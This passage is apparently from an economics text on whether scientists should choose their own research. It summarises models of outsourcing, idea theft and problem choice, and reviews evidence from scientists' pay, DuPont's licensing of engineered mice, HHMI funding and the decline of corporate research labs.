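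If the alternative has a 75 percent chance of turning up, the company scientist makes little effort, but this hardly matters. The firm expects 90 from the alternative and 5 from the original, so it should keep the work in-house. In general, outsourcing is better when the chance of an alternative is below

2 − *ρ*/(*uR*),

where *R* is the value of the original project, *ρ* the value of the alternative, and *u* the chance of success at a university. Here the threshold is 50 percent.

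Firms keep too much research in-house by this measure, because they ignore the scientific value of finishing it. If success also gave society knowledge worth 20 that the firm could not sell, the best threshold for society would be 75 percent. With a 60 percent chance of an alternative, for example, the firm would do the work itself, although society would gain more if a university did it.

Lacetera tested the idea on 171 contracts between biotechnology companies and universities, hospitals or other nonprofits. Research that applies to many diseases should be less likely to lose out to a better alternative, so companies should ask for less control over it. In the ten contracts that covered more than two disease areas, companies held none of four major rights, which included ending the work without cause and changing the research programme. Across all contracts, companies held an average of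 about 0.5 of these rights. Longer projects leave more time for alternatives to appear, and companies were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to have the right to end projects planned for over two years. Lacetera calls these results suggestive, and ten contracts are too few to provide strong evidence.

A company might concede majority control over which research it funds. In an agreement between the drug company Novartis and the University of California, Berkeley, Novartis held only two of the five seats on the committee that chose which of the Berkeley scientists' proposals to fund. The parties did not renew the deal in 2003. Lacetera suggests that opposition to genetically modified food had narrowed the uses of the research, which would make control more valuable to Novartis, but also mentions public distrust of the university's role as a possible reason.

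A company's right to stop a project can keep scientists working on it when they are tempted to spend the money on something else. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* models a company that cannot specify the research in a contract and worries that its grant will subsidise the researchers' other work. The best contract lets the company end the agreement and take broad property rights when it does. The threat of termination deters the researchers from diverting the money, and the cost of terminating deters the company from doing so opportunistically. In a sample of 580 biotechnology agreements, termination options were more common when the research was hard to specify.

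The scientist in Lacetera's model is committed to the project and fears interruption, while the researcher in the other model would rather be doing something else. Companies probably deal with both kinds of researcher, which may be why contracts often limit a company's right to terminate without removing it. In Lacetera's sample, a company with this right might have to wait before using it, or pay for commitments the researchers had already made.

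### Ideas that others can take

Polanyi's jigsaw helpers work best in sight of one another because any of them might notice the next piece that fits. Hellmann and Perotti (2011), in *The Circulation of Ideas in Firms and Markets*, examine the danger that when work is this open, someone who sees an unfinished idea can also take it.

The ideas in their model are too vague to patent and worthless until someone with the right expertise completes them. The inventor doesn't know who that is and has to approach one person after another. If a listener has the missing expertise, the two develop the idea together. If not, the listener still knows the idea. Both would lose by competing, so when the listener has no idea of their own to lose, each has an even chance of taking the inventor's idea further.

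Some people will therefore create nothing and try to profit from the ideas they hear. To illustrate with the model's equations, suppose that each listener has a 20 percent chance of having the right expertise, a completed idea is worth 100, and people value a payoff one period away at 90 percent of the same payoff today. Society would gain from any idea that costs less than about 64 to create, but in an open market nobody will create one that costs more than about 14. Even at a cost of 5, about 42 percent of the people looking for partners have no idea of their own to offer. Someone eventually completes every idea, but its inventor has only a 48 percent chance of taking part.

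Asking listeners to sign a non-disclosure agreement may not solve the problem, because the model always has a stable outcome in which nobody signs. In that outcome, an inventor whose listener refuses to sign does better to share the idea anyway than to wait for the next person, who will probably refuse too. Listeners know this, so they have no reason to sign. If ideas are plentiful enough, an outcome in which everyone signs is not stable.

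Firms offer a better solution. Employees can discuss ideas with one another because trade secret law forbids them to take the ideas elsewhere. The firm records who had each idea and promises that person a bonus if colleagues complete it. It keeps the promise because breaking it would ruin its reputation with the whole staff. However, the right expertise may lie outside the firm. If each colleague has a 20 percent chance of having the expertise an idea needs, and an employee can consult five colleagues, about a third of the firm's ideas will go unmatched.

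Hellmann and Perotti show that a firm should let employees leave with ideas it cannot use. If it demanded a share of their later profits, it would have to pay them more to join. Their main result is that firms and open markets support each other, since firms protect the creation of ideas and markets complete many of the ideas that firms cannot use. For some range of costs, all ideas start in firms because nobody outside would find creating one worthwhile.

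This is a case for controlling publication, not the choice of research problem. A battery company could let its chemist study anything and still forbid the chemist to discuss the work at a conference. The case is weaker for universities than for entrepreneurs, because a scientist who publishes first can get credit for an idea that someone else completes, and the model does not include this reward. Where publishing first advances a scientist's career, open exchange may produce many more ideas than it does in the example.

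### Rivals who choose the same problem

Scientists learn from publications what their rivals have solved, but too many of them can still choose the same problem next. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show that this happens even if inventors receive the full social value of their work, so that Arrow's appropriability problem does not arise.

Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. Suppose solving the lucrative problem is worth 100 and solving the other is worth 70. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 40 percent chance of solving it. Two working on the same problem have a 60 percent chance between them, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

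The expected value is 68 if the two researchers work on different problems and 60 if both choose the lucrative one. But if one is already working on the lucrative problem, the other would rather join, since half of 60 is 30 and working alone on the second problem brings 28. The second researcher's 30 includes 10 that the first would otherwise have earned. A single company employing both would count this loss and assign them to different problems.

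Competition also causes researchers to solve the best problems too soon. In another example from the paper, two problems are worth 3 and 1, and a problem has a 37.5 percent chance of being solved if one researcher works on it and a 50 percent chance if two do. With only one period, splitting up is as good as both working on the better problem. With two periods, splitting up at the start has an expected value of 2.55, compared with 2.50 for both starting on the better problem. If the better problem is still unsolved after the first period, both can work on it in the second. Rivals still both start with the better problem, because a researcher who waited to work on it would bear the loss from waiting but share the benefit.

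Hopenhayn and Squintani measure a problem's attractiveness by its expected return, so an easy problem of modest value can also draw too many researchers. In a simple calculation where researchers cannot switch problems, the best allocation yields up to about 20 percent more value than competition. They expect larger losses when researchers can switch, because each time a problem is solved, all the losing teams must start again elsewhere. The bias toward attractive problems disappears if researchers lose nothing by switching and extra researchers never get in each other's way.

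Patents do not correct this, because they reward solutions but let anyone work on an open problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable or less feasible lines of research, and count academic tenure as one such subsidy. They also observe that some areas of academic research become fashionable. If professors compete for priority as firms compete for patents, freedom from managers will not prevent crowding. Polanyi's scientists coordinate well on which piece of the puzzle to fit next, but nothing in his account makes them consider the loss to rivals when they fit it first.

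Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find two distortions in how firms choose research projects. Firms race to finish easy projects of lower value, and they take on difficult projects if they can capture a larger share of the social value. Research can therefore be too cautious in one industry and too ambitious in another. Patents and prizes may not help, because the right reward depends on the value of possible inventions that nobody made. According to another version of the abstract, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may even do worse than no policy.

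*Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall) studies how firms chose between vaccines and treatments, and between new and repurposed compounds, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the model, the high payoffs in a crisis attract more competitors, which can increase the total amount of research, but the competition also moves effort towards less promising inventions that firms can finish sooner.

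### Value that the firm cannot capture

Even a firm with no rivals may choose badly if it captures a larger share of the value of some projects than of others. In a hypothetical example that ignores wages, project A is worth 100 to society and 60 to the firm. Project B is worth 300 to society but only 10 to the firm, perhaps because competitors could copy the result. Both are equally likely to succeed.

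The firm always picks A. Suppose researchers who choose freely pick A 30 percent of the time, B 30 percent of the time and worthless work the other 40 percent. A contributes 30 and B contributes 90, so the researchers produce 120 for every 100 the firm produces.

The result reverses if researchers choose B only 20 percent of the time and worthless work 50 percent, because they then produce 30 from A and 60 from B, or 90 in all. With A fixed at 30 percent, the two arrangements produce the same value when researchers choose B about 23 percent of the time. Freedom can therefore produce more even if most scientists don't choose well, as long as enough of them are drawn to work that is valuable but unprofitable. The result also depends on B's value. If B were worth 150 instead of 300, even the first group would produce only 75.

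A funder could do better than either by promising the firm 51 for succeeding at B. The firm would then earn 61 from B and 60 from A, and society would get 300. But the funder would have to know that B exists and roughly what it is worth, and Bryan and Lemus find that ordinary patents and prizes lack this information. The case for letting researchers choose is strongest when they can recognise a project like B and the funder cannot.

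"Freedom" means something slightly different in each model. It can be the right to choose a project, to finish it or to talk about it, and a scientist may have one of these rights without the others.

| Model | What favours freedom | What favours direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | A product many stages away | A product close to sale |
| Aghion and Tirole | A scientist who searches harder when in charge | A manager who already knows the projects well |
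| Lacetera | Little chance of a more profitable alternative | A high chance of one |
| Hellmann and Perotti | Missing expertise that lies outside the firm | Ideas that are costly to create and easy to take |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | Subsidies that make neglected problems worth choosing | One organisation that can spread researchers across problems |
| Uncaptured value (illustration) | Researchers who often choose B | Researchers who often choose worthless work |

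## Testing whether research freedom changes wages and discoveries

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, universities can do research cheaply because scientists will accept lower pay to choose their own work. This is hard to check with ordinary salary data because able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Suppose an able biologist could earn $120,000 in a job with no research freedom or $100,000 in one with plenty of it, and a less able biologist could earn $84,000 or $70,000. Either would earn a sixth less in the job with freedom. But if the able biologist takes that job and the less able one takes the job without freedom, a salary survey will show the job with freedom paying $16,000 more.

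### Pay and freedom in competing job offers

Scott Stern, whose estimates Aghion and colleagues cite, avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at leading medical centres and universities. The main sample consisted of 164 offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce*, Williams's 2015 lecture notes from MIT. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the scientist could continue a postdoctoral project.

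Offers from science-oriented employers paid slightly more before Stern adjusted for who received them, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, these employers' offers paid about 17 percent less (an estimate of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary). A similar gap remained after Stern excluded academic jobs.

Most of these measures are about publishing, and only the last is about the choice of problem. Another of Stern's tests, which ranked each person's job offers by pay, comes closer to measuring control over the research agenda. Jobs that let scientists choose their own projects tended to rank lower. So did jobs with good research colleagues, which suggests that scientists were giving up money for several things at once.

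The measured wage discount may be smaller than the value scientists place on science-oriented jobs. Stern allows that taking part in open science may make a company more productive, and that its scientists may get some of the gain through higher wages. If a biologist would give up $20,000 for a science-oriented job, but the employer passes on $8,000 of its gain, the salary will be only $12,000 lower.

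Stern found that accepted and rejected offers were similar, which makes it less likely that the low offers came from employers who were not seriously trying to hire. Scientists with one offer also received terms similar to those offered to scientists with several. Still, 66 biologists from elite institutions are a narrow base for a claim about scientists in general.

The results also don't show why the biologists accepted lower pay. As Williams points out, they may have wanted publications to prove their ability to later employers. In that case, the lower pay is partly an investment in their careers, and a company that offers freedom now may have to pay higher wages in a few years, when its scientists have become well known.

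### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

An average discount can also hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for jobs that were identical except for the company's publishing rules. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

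Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied a larger group of over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. They found that some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of pay, but more than a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay.

This is compatible with Stern's result, because the premium companies have to pay depends on how many people they need. If 100 scientists are looking for company jobs and 35 of them don't care about publishing, secretive companies can fill 30 vacancies without paying a premium. To fill 50, they have to offer enough to attract 15 people who do care. Stern's survey measured the gap between actual offers in one such market, while Sauermann and Roach asked what each person would require.

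A company that hires only scientists who don't care about publishing may miss more able ones, who tend to care more about it. In an earlier version of the paper, Sauermann and Roach (2011) found that more able scientists also expect higher pay whatever the publishing rules. A company that lets them publish therefore still has to pay them more than other scientists, and one that forbids publishing has to pay them even more.

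People also sort themselves between sectors before they receive job offers. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary, access to resources, and work close to a product. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, such people have a higher *α*, the chance of preferring the practical strategy, and perhaps a lower *z*, which measures how much they dislike being overruled. Companies can hire them for a smaller premium than the average scientist would demand, so this selection reduces the universities' cost advantage.

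The surveys don't measure *z* directly, though, because they asked about publication and not about the choice of problem.

*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found a 28 percent pay gap between academic and industrial scientists, which fell to 13 percent after accounting for self-selection and personal characteristics. The pay academics give up by staying in a university also depends on their work, since their estimated wage in industry was higher if they spent more time on development and lower if they spent more time on research.

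A gap of 13 percent is even smaller than Stern's estimates, which were already low for the basic model. The wage evidence supports the assumption that many scientists will accept lower wages in exchange for freedom, but the wage gaps are too small for cheap labour alone to explain why universities do so much early research. The case for academic freedom therefore depends more on what free researchers discover.

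### How DuPont's mice became available

If scientists who choose their own problems often depart from the obvious line of research, they should use a new research tool to pursue many different lines of research. Murray and colleagues looked for this pattern in research on genetically engineered mice.

Two of the main tools were Knock-out, which removes a chosen gene, and Cre-lox, which can turn a gene off in one organ or tissue. The University of Utah held a patent on Knock-out but never enforced it against other researchers. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit mouse repository in Maine, supplied the mice at roughly the cost of providing them.

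DuPont, which controlled Cre-lox, was much stricter. Its licence required annual progress reports on experiments, limited the informal exchange of mice between academics, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial application. Few institutions signed. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent. DuPont did not tell academics what to study, but they complained that it was reducing their freedom to pursue their own research agendas.

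In July 1998, DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed on a free licence for academic research. Universities could share Cre-lox mice using a one-page form, and the Jackson Laboratory began to distribute them. A year later, a similar agreement covered Oncomice, which carry genes that make them prone to cancer. This second agreement changed access less because the Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying Oncomice in defiance of DuPont.

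Neither agreement changed access to Knock-out mice, so research on them indicates what would probably have happened to Cre-lox research without the agreement. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose citations to papers describing Knock-out mice rise from 20 a year to 24, or 20 percent, while citations to papers describing Cre-lox mice rise from 10 to 18. If Cre-lox citations had also grown by 20 percent, they would have reached 12. The estimated effect of the agreement is the increase from 12 to 18, or 50 percent.

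The method fails if the two groups were already growing at different rates or if scientists postponed projects until the agreement came. Murray and colleagues found no detectable difference in citations between the DuPont mice and Knock-out mice before the agreements. They also argue that few people could have predicted when the NIH and DuPont would settle or on what terms.

Murray and colleagues' sample contained 2,171 papers, each describing a new mouse. Only 28 described Cre-lox mice, 102 described Oncomice, and 146 described mice with natural mutations. Most of the rest described Knock-out mice. The researchers treated each later citation as a sign that someone had used the mouse, and adjusted for the paper's age and for general changes in citation over time.

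Citations rose by 47 percent for Cre-lox papers and 27 percent for Oncomouse papers, relative to the comparison group. For the two technologies together, the effect was 22 percent in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period, and 43 percent later. The growth in the effect is consistent with the first new projects leading to others.

Murray and colleagues checked whether the extra research went in new directions using the keywords that an indexing service had attached to each citing paper. They counted a keyword as new if no earlier paper citing the same mouse had it. According to Aghion's 2010 article on the mouse research, papers with new keywords accounted for the 47 percent rise in public-sector work on Cre-lox, and papers with keywords already linked to those mice did not increase in the same way.

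Across both agreements, citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before also rose by 38 percent, compared with a statistically insignificant 13 percent for those who had. The growth in Cre-lox citations came mainly in basic research journals, while the growth for Oncomice came in applied ones. Murray and colleagues attribute this difference to the earlier rules, under which scientists could get Oncomice for basic work but risked trouble if they moved towards an application, while Cre-lox mice were hard to get for any purpose.

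Some of the increase may not have been new research. A few academics had been sharing mice informally against their universities' advice, and anyone who had avoided mentioning those mice in print could cite them openly after 1998. This seems unlikely to explain the new keywords, since scientists already using a mouse would mostly have continued with the same subject.

The experiment changed academics' access to the mice and did not assign scientists to companies or universities. Academics could choose their own problems both before and after 1998. The results show that scientists with this freedom explore more when they can get the tools they need, but not that company scientists with the same mice would have explored less. About 97.5 percent of the citing papers had at least one author from a public institution, which left too little company research to compare.

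Open access could also have discouraged people from making new engineered mice, since they would capture less of the value. The published 2016 version of the study by Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of these mice. Most of the people creating them were probably working for scientific credit, which wider use would increase, so the result may not apply to companies that depend on selling their research tools.

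### Public and private work on the same mice

Aghion's article also compares the two sectors directly, using patents as well as papers. The comparison has no control group and only tracks what public and private researchers produced after the new tools appeared.

Researchers at public institutions wrote almost all the papers. Collaborations with companies made up less than 2.5 percent of the papers on Knock-out mice, and company scientists alone wrote a negligible number. Paper output stayed high for years. Patents were more evenly divided. Companies and public institutions applied for roughly equal numbers of Knock-out patents until 1998, when companies moved ahead, but company patenting fell quickly after 2002. For Cre-lox, company patenting again peaked higher and fell faster, while public-sector patenting changed more gradually.

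Aghion interprets the company pattern as a "gold rush", in which firms took up projects close to a product and left when these ran out. This fits the prediction that academic research branches into new lines and therefore lasts longer. But companies often keep research secret, so the shortage of company papers is weak evidence of what their scientists were studying. The database also included only patents that the US Patent Office had granted by the end of 2009, when some applications from the previous few years would still have been pending. This could exaggerate the decline, though not obviously more for companies than for universities.

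Selection could produce the same pattern. If researchers who like long, open-ended projects prefer universities, academic work on mice will last longer even if employers don't change what researchers do.

### Why tolerance of failure should matter

A scientist who is free to choose a risky project may still avoid it if one failure would end the funding. In the economist Gustavo Manso's model of this problem, a person chooses between a familiar method and an untested one, and can learn from the first attempt before making a second.

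Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method is based on an idea that has a 50 percent chance of being right. If the idea is right, the method works 80 percent of the time; if not, it never works. A scientist with two grants in a row can try the new method first, then use it again if it works or return to the familiar one if it fails. On average this produces 1.02 successes, compared with 1.00 from using the familiar method twice.

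If the funder cancels the second grant after a failure, the new method produces 0.72 successes and the familiar one 0.75. The scientist will choose the familiar method, even though the new one was better when both grants were secure.

The timing of rewards also matters. Starting with the new method lowers the chance of success in the first grant from 50 to 40 percent, but raises it in the second from 50 to 62 percent. A bonus for early success therefore discourages exploration, while a bonus for late success encourages it. Manso concluded that a contract meant to encourage exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay for long-term success. The later reward is necessary because tolerance of failure would also appeal to a scientist who did no work.

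### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

Two American funders of biomedical research use something close to these two kinds of contract. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, chooses scientists and gives them wide freedom over what to study. The NIH mostly funds proposals for particular projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists who had worked under each system.

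HHMI and NIH fund researchers on different terms. The blog Nintil, in a critique of the study, puts the renewal rate for HHMI investigators at more than 80 percent and their median period of support at 16 years. The first review is lenient, and investigators who lose their appointment get two more years of funding to wind down. Azoulay and colleagues describe NIH review cycles as short and unforgiving of failure. They give the typical length of a standard NIH grant as three years, but Nintil found that fewer than a tenth of these grants ran for three years or less.

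Azoulay and colleagues compared how research output changed for two groups: 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, earlier high-impact papers and NIH funding, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI investigators.

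In the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more "flops", papers with fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Their papers' keywords were newer and changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

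Azoulay and colleagues regard the flops as important evidence. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do brilliant work, those people should have had more hits but not more flops, whereas people who take bigger risks should have more of both.

The number of papers rose 39 percent and the number of flops rose 35 percent, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The extra flops are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since a laboratory that received more money and did more of the same kind of work would also publish more flops. The extra hits are harder to explain this way because they rose much faster than total output.

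### Selection, money and prestige

Nintil's main objection is that the HHMI investigators were better scientists to begin with. The table shows the investigators' average as a multiple of the comparison group's, before any statistical adjustment.

| Measure | Before appointment | End of career |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5 percent | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1 percent | 2.28 | 2.65 |
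| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Weighting can correct for differences that appear in the data, but HHMI's panel also interviewed candidates and could notice things that aren't in publication records. The statistical model explained only 16 percent of the variation in who was appointed. Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled, while others have been lucky and will do worse later. The comparison group's output of top papers did fall after the appointment date. If the panel could tell skill from luck, the two groups' output would have diverged even without the award.

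Azoulay and colleagues had several answers. They interviewed senior HHMI administrators about what the panel looked for and built those criteria into the weighting. Before appointment, the two groups were similar in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them, so HHMI did not appear to have picked people who were already exploring. The panels for the early-career prizes included the same kinds of people, who would have been about as good at spotting future explorers. Scientists also could not apply to HHMI themselves at the time, because universities nominated them for a small number of places.

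Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. A university that knows what HHMI likes can nominate its boldest researchers. The 96 percent figure also comes from a method more open to bias from trends that began before the appointment, and the paper's alternative method gives 43 percent. For the age of keywords, Nintil notes that the alternative method finds no significant effect, and that the other estimates are about 0.027 years, or ten days. The evidence that HHMI investigators produce more top papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they move to newer topics.

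Even a perfectly matched comparison group would not isolate the effect of freedom, because HHMI also provides money and security. An appointment is worth roughly $1 million a year. Some of this probably replaced other funding, since the investigators went from receiving more NIH money than the comparison group to receiving less. But the study doesn't show how the same scientists would have done with $1 million a year for projects that someone else had approved.

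The award also brings prestige, which can raise citations without any change in the research. The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* describes later work by Azoulay that matched each paper HHMI investigators had published before their appointment with another paper that had the same citation history. After the appointment, some of the investigators' papers were cited more than their matches. The increase was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals. Some of the apparent gain in top papers could come from this extra attention.

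### The Pioneer Award and the cost of scaling up

HHMI supports only about 250 investigators, and Azoulay has said it isn't clear how well the model would work on a larger scale. The NIH has a similar programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation summarised by Nintil compared the 35 scientists who won it from 2004 to 2006 with finalists, HHMI investigators and holders of ordinary NIH grants. The comparison used citation counts and ratings of 1,923 papers by 94 experts.

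The Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators, and better than the finalists or a matched group with ordinary grants. The finalists are a more convincing comparison group than most because they nearly won. But their citation records were already slightly weaker than the Pioneers', and the panel may have been right to rank them lower.

The award looks less impressive per dollar. The same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. A funder who wants the largest volume of useful work should probably prefer ordinary grants. One who thinks a few exceptional papers matter most might still prefer Pioneer awards, but the evaluation did not report the number of top papers per dollar.

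It is also unclear how much the award changed what people studied. In an earlier evaluation of 21 Pioneers, seven had changed direction and six thought their project had failed, which suggests that they used their freedom and took risks. But about 80 percent of the applicants who didn't win pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway, with other grants or no funding.

Funders could instead start many projects and stop the weak ones early. Nintil cites a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which this approach produces the most breakthroughs, but objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Scientists who expect an early review will avoid proposing projects that take ten years to show results, so the funder may never see the best ideas.

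A better test would assign funding at random. A funder could draw lots among equally promising finalists, letting half spend their money on anything and requiring the other half to complete a fixed project. Both groups would get the same amount for the same number of years, so any later difference in what they studied would come from the funder's steering. The NIH could also learn from its own staff scientists, who receive about a tenth of its funding and don't depend on outside grants. But in 2020 Azoulay and Li wrote that they knew of no evidence comparing research that scientists propose themselves with research that goes through an organisation's chain of command.

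## The decline of corporate basic research and its return in AI companies

Large American companies once paid scientists to do research with something close to academic freedom. The companies had the right to direct them but often chose not to. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) dates the best years of the corporate laboratory from the 1930s to the 1980s. After that, many leading companies closed their laboratories or turned them towards applications.

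*The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms R&D Productivity* (Knott and Vinokurova, 2021) uses the historian Leonard Reich's definition of an industrial laboratory as one that is separate from the factory, employs trained scientists, and is "somewhat insulated from immediate demands, yet responsive to long-term company needs". How insulated the scientists were depended largely on where their funding came from.

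### Bell Labs, DuPont and Xerox PARC

Companies built these laboratories partly because they could not get the science elsewhere. Arora and Belenzon found that in the 1920s and 1930s, the firms most likely to invest in research used advanced technology in fields where American universities lagged, such as electronics and polymer chemistry.

AT&T paid for research at Bell Labs largely through fees from its local telephone companies. Regulators let those companies recover the cost in telephone charges, so callers paid for the research. Because AT&T had a near-monopoly, no competitor could undercut it by doing without a laboratory.

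Managers at Bell Labs chose the broad fields of research and gave scientists a lot of freedom within them. In 1945 they set up a group to study semiconductors, partly because AT&T wanted something more reliable than vacuum tubes and mechanical switches. Two physicists in the group, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, followed their own line of experiments and built the first transistor in 1947. In the OECD's terms, this was oriented basic research.

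DuPont paid for basic research out of its profits from chemicals. In 1927 its research director, Charles Stine, persuaded the company to fund research without an immediate product in mind, and the next year he hired the chemist Wallace Carothers from Harvard. Carothers studied how small molecules join into long chains, which scientists then disputed. A new director pressed for commercial results in the 1930s, and Carothers's group made nylon in 1935. DuPont had the money to develop it and, as Arora and Belenzon point out, faced little competition.

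Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 with profits from photocopiers. The centre was across the country from the main copier laboratories, which gave its scientists some practical protection from interference.

PARC's laser printer shows how much that distance could matter. In the late 1960s Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's laboratory near Rochester, New York, wanted to use a laser to write images directly onto a copier's drum. His manager told him to stop, but Starkweather carried on quietly, transferred to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer there. Xerox began selling a commercial version in 1977.

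The engineer chose the project and one manager used formal authority to block it, but it survived because Xerox had a second laboratory with different managers. Xerox still captured much of the value. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020 working version) notes that inventions close to the copier business, such as the laser printer, let Xerox recoup its investment in PARC, at least for a time.

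PARC also invented the graphical user interface, the windows and icons through which most people now use computers. Apple and Microsoft earned most of the money from it. PARC's researchers had similar freedom in developing the interface and the laser printer, but only the printer suited the factories, customers and sales force that Xerox already had for its copiers.

### What 4,608 companies published

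Famous laboratories are a poor guide to companies in general, since people remember them for their successes. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, covers 4,608 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. Every company had spent money on research and development (R&D) and held at least one patent.

They counted a scientific article as a company's if at least one author worked there, which gave 452,297 articles in science and engineering. They used articles to measure research and patents to measure development. This division is rough because companies can keep research secret, but it avoids relying on their own accounts of which spending counts as research.

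The average number of articles from companies that published at all fell by about 60 percent over the period, while the average number of patents doubled. IBM is an extreme example of this shift.

| Year | IBM articles | IBM patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 594 | 384 |
| 1992 | 1,212 | 853 |
| 2006 | 602 | 3,626 |

The average could fall without any company changing its behaviour if new companies that publish little joined the stock market. Arora and colleagues therefore also compared each company with itself over time. Among publishing companies, the decline was close to 40 percent per decade without this comparison and about 20 percent with it, so roughly half of it came from newcomers. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut back by about 25 percent per decade, from around 19 articles a year to 14.

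Most of the decline was in the better work. The number of articles in the most-cited quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

### What investors paid for science

Arora and colleagues then asked whether investors still valued research. They gave each company a *stock* of publications, in which every article loses 15 percent of its weight each year. A company that published 15 average articles every year would eventually have a stock of 100. They built a similar stock for patents and estimated how a company's market value varied with each stock.

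The estimates are elasticities, which relate percentage changes. For companies with established research programmes, the elasticity for publications was about 0.06 in the 1980s, so a company with 10 percent more publications was worth about 0.6 percent more. The average company in this group had a market value of $4,224 million and a publication stock of 286. One publication therefore went with

0.06 × $4,224 million / 286 ≈ $900,000

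of market value. A decade later the elasticity was 0.02 and the figure was about $295,000. The elasticity for patents showed no downward trend.

Publications are a proxy for the scientists, equipment and knowledge behind them, and companies with good laboratories may have had other advantages too. Writing another paper would therefore not necessarily have added $900,000 to a company's value. But the fall in the estimate still helps to separate two reasons for cutting research.

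Arora and colleagues tentatively conclude that corporate research declined more because its benefits to companies had fallen than because of any rise in costs. Higher costs alone would have reduced new research but made companies' existing research capacity more valuable, just as higher building costs make existing houses more valuable. Instead, the price of that capacity fell along with the amount of new research.

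The decline in publications does not seem to be the result of companies continuing their research but keeping it secret. If it were, they should have cut the applied articles most useful to competitors, but the decline was steepest in the leading journals, which publish mostly basic research. They should also have kept paying for other companies' scientific ability, but they did not.

To check the second point, Arora and colleagues studied 26,884 acquisitions. In the earlier half of the period, buyers paid more for companies with more publications (an elasticity of 0.17). In the later half, this premium disappeared, while the premium for patents held steady. Scientists at the acquired companies also began to publish less after a takeover, which had not happened in deals before 1997. This evidence is limited because only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything before the sale,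 and most of those had published very little.

Drug companies were a partial exception. Their publications increased, as did those of energy companies, and the stock-market value of their science showed no clear decline. Even so, both industries published less in the most influential journals.

### Explanations for the decline

Companies kept using new science in their inventions while producing less of it themselves. Among companies that published research, scientific articles made up a growing share of the references in their patents, and the average age of those articles stayed at about ten years. These patterns don't support the simplest explanation for the decline, that science had become less useful for making products.

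*Killing the Golden Goose* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, tested several other explanations. The published article omits some of these tests and only discusses the causes, so the earlier results are best treated as leads for further research.

Nelson argued in 1959 that a company with many product lines is more likely to find a use for whatever its scientists discover. Companies that narrowed their range of businesses cut publications more than others, and the market value of publications fell only in those companies. But the average company narrowed too little to account for most of the decline. Its sales became only about 6.5 percent more concentrated over the whole period.

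**Global competition.** Chinese goods rose from 2 to 5 percent of the average industry's imports between 1998 and 2008. In industries where that share rose faster, companies cut publications, R&D spending and physical investment but patented more. When Arora and colleagues controlled for Chinese imports, the downward trend in publications over those years disappeared. But company science had been losing value since well before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and industries that were running out of radical ideas may also have been the easiest for cheap imports to enter. Economists also disagree about the effect on patents, and one study found that American firms exposed to Chinese competition patented less.

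A company has less need to make its own discoveries if it can buy them. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged American universities to patent and license their work, and venture capital paid for scientists to start companies. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratories meant to absorb outside science, and argues that companies needed them less as universities and start-ups began to commercialise discoveries themselves.

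The timing fits, and so does a survey of more than 6,000 American firms that the 2018 article cites. About half of the firms that innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product came from outside. Most of these outside inventions came from customers, suppliers and other ordinary firms. Universities, start-ups and other technology specialists supplied only 17 percent of all the inventions, but theirs were the most valuable.

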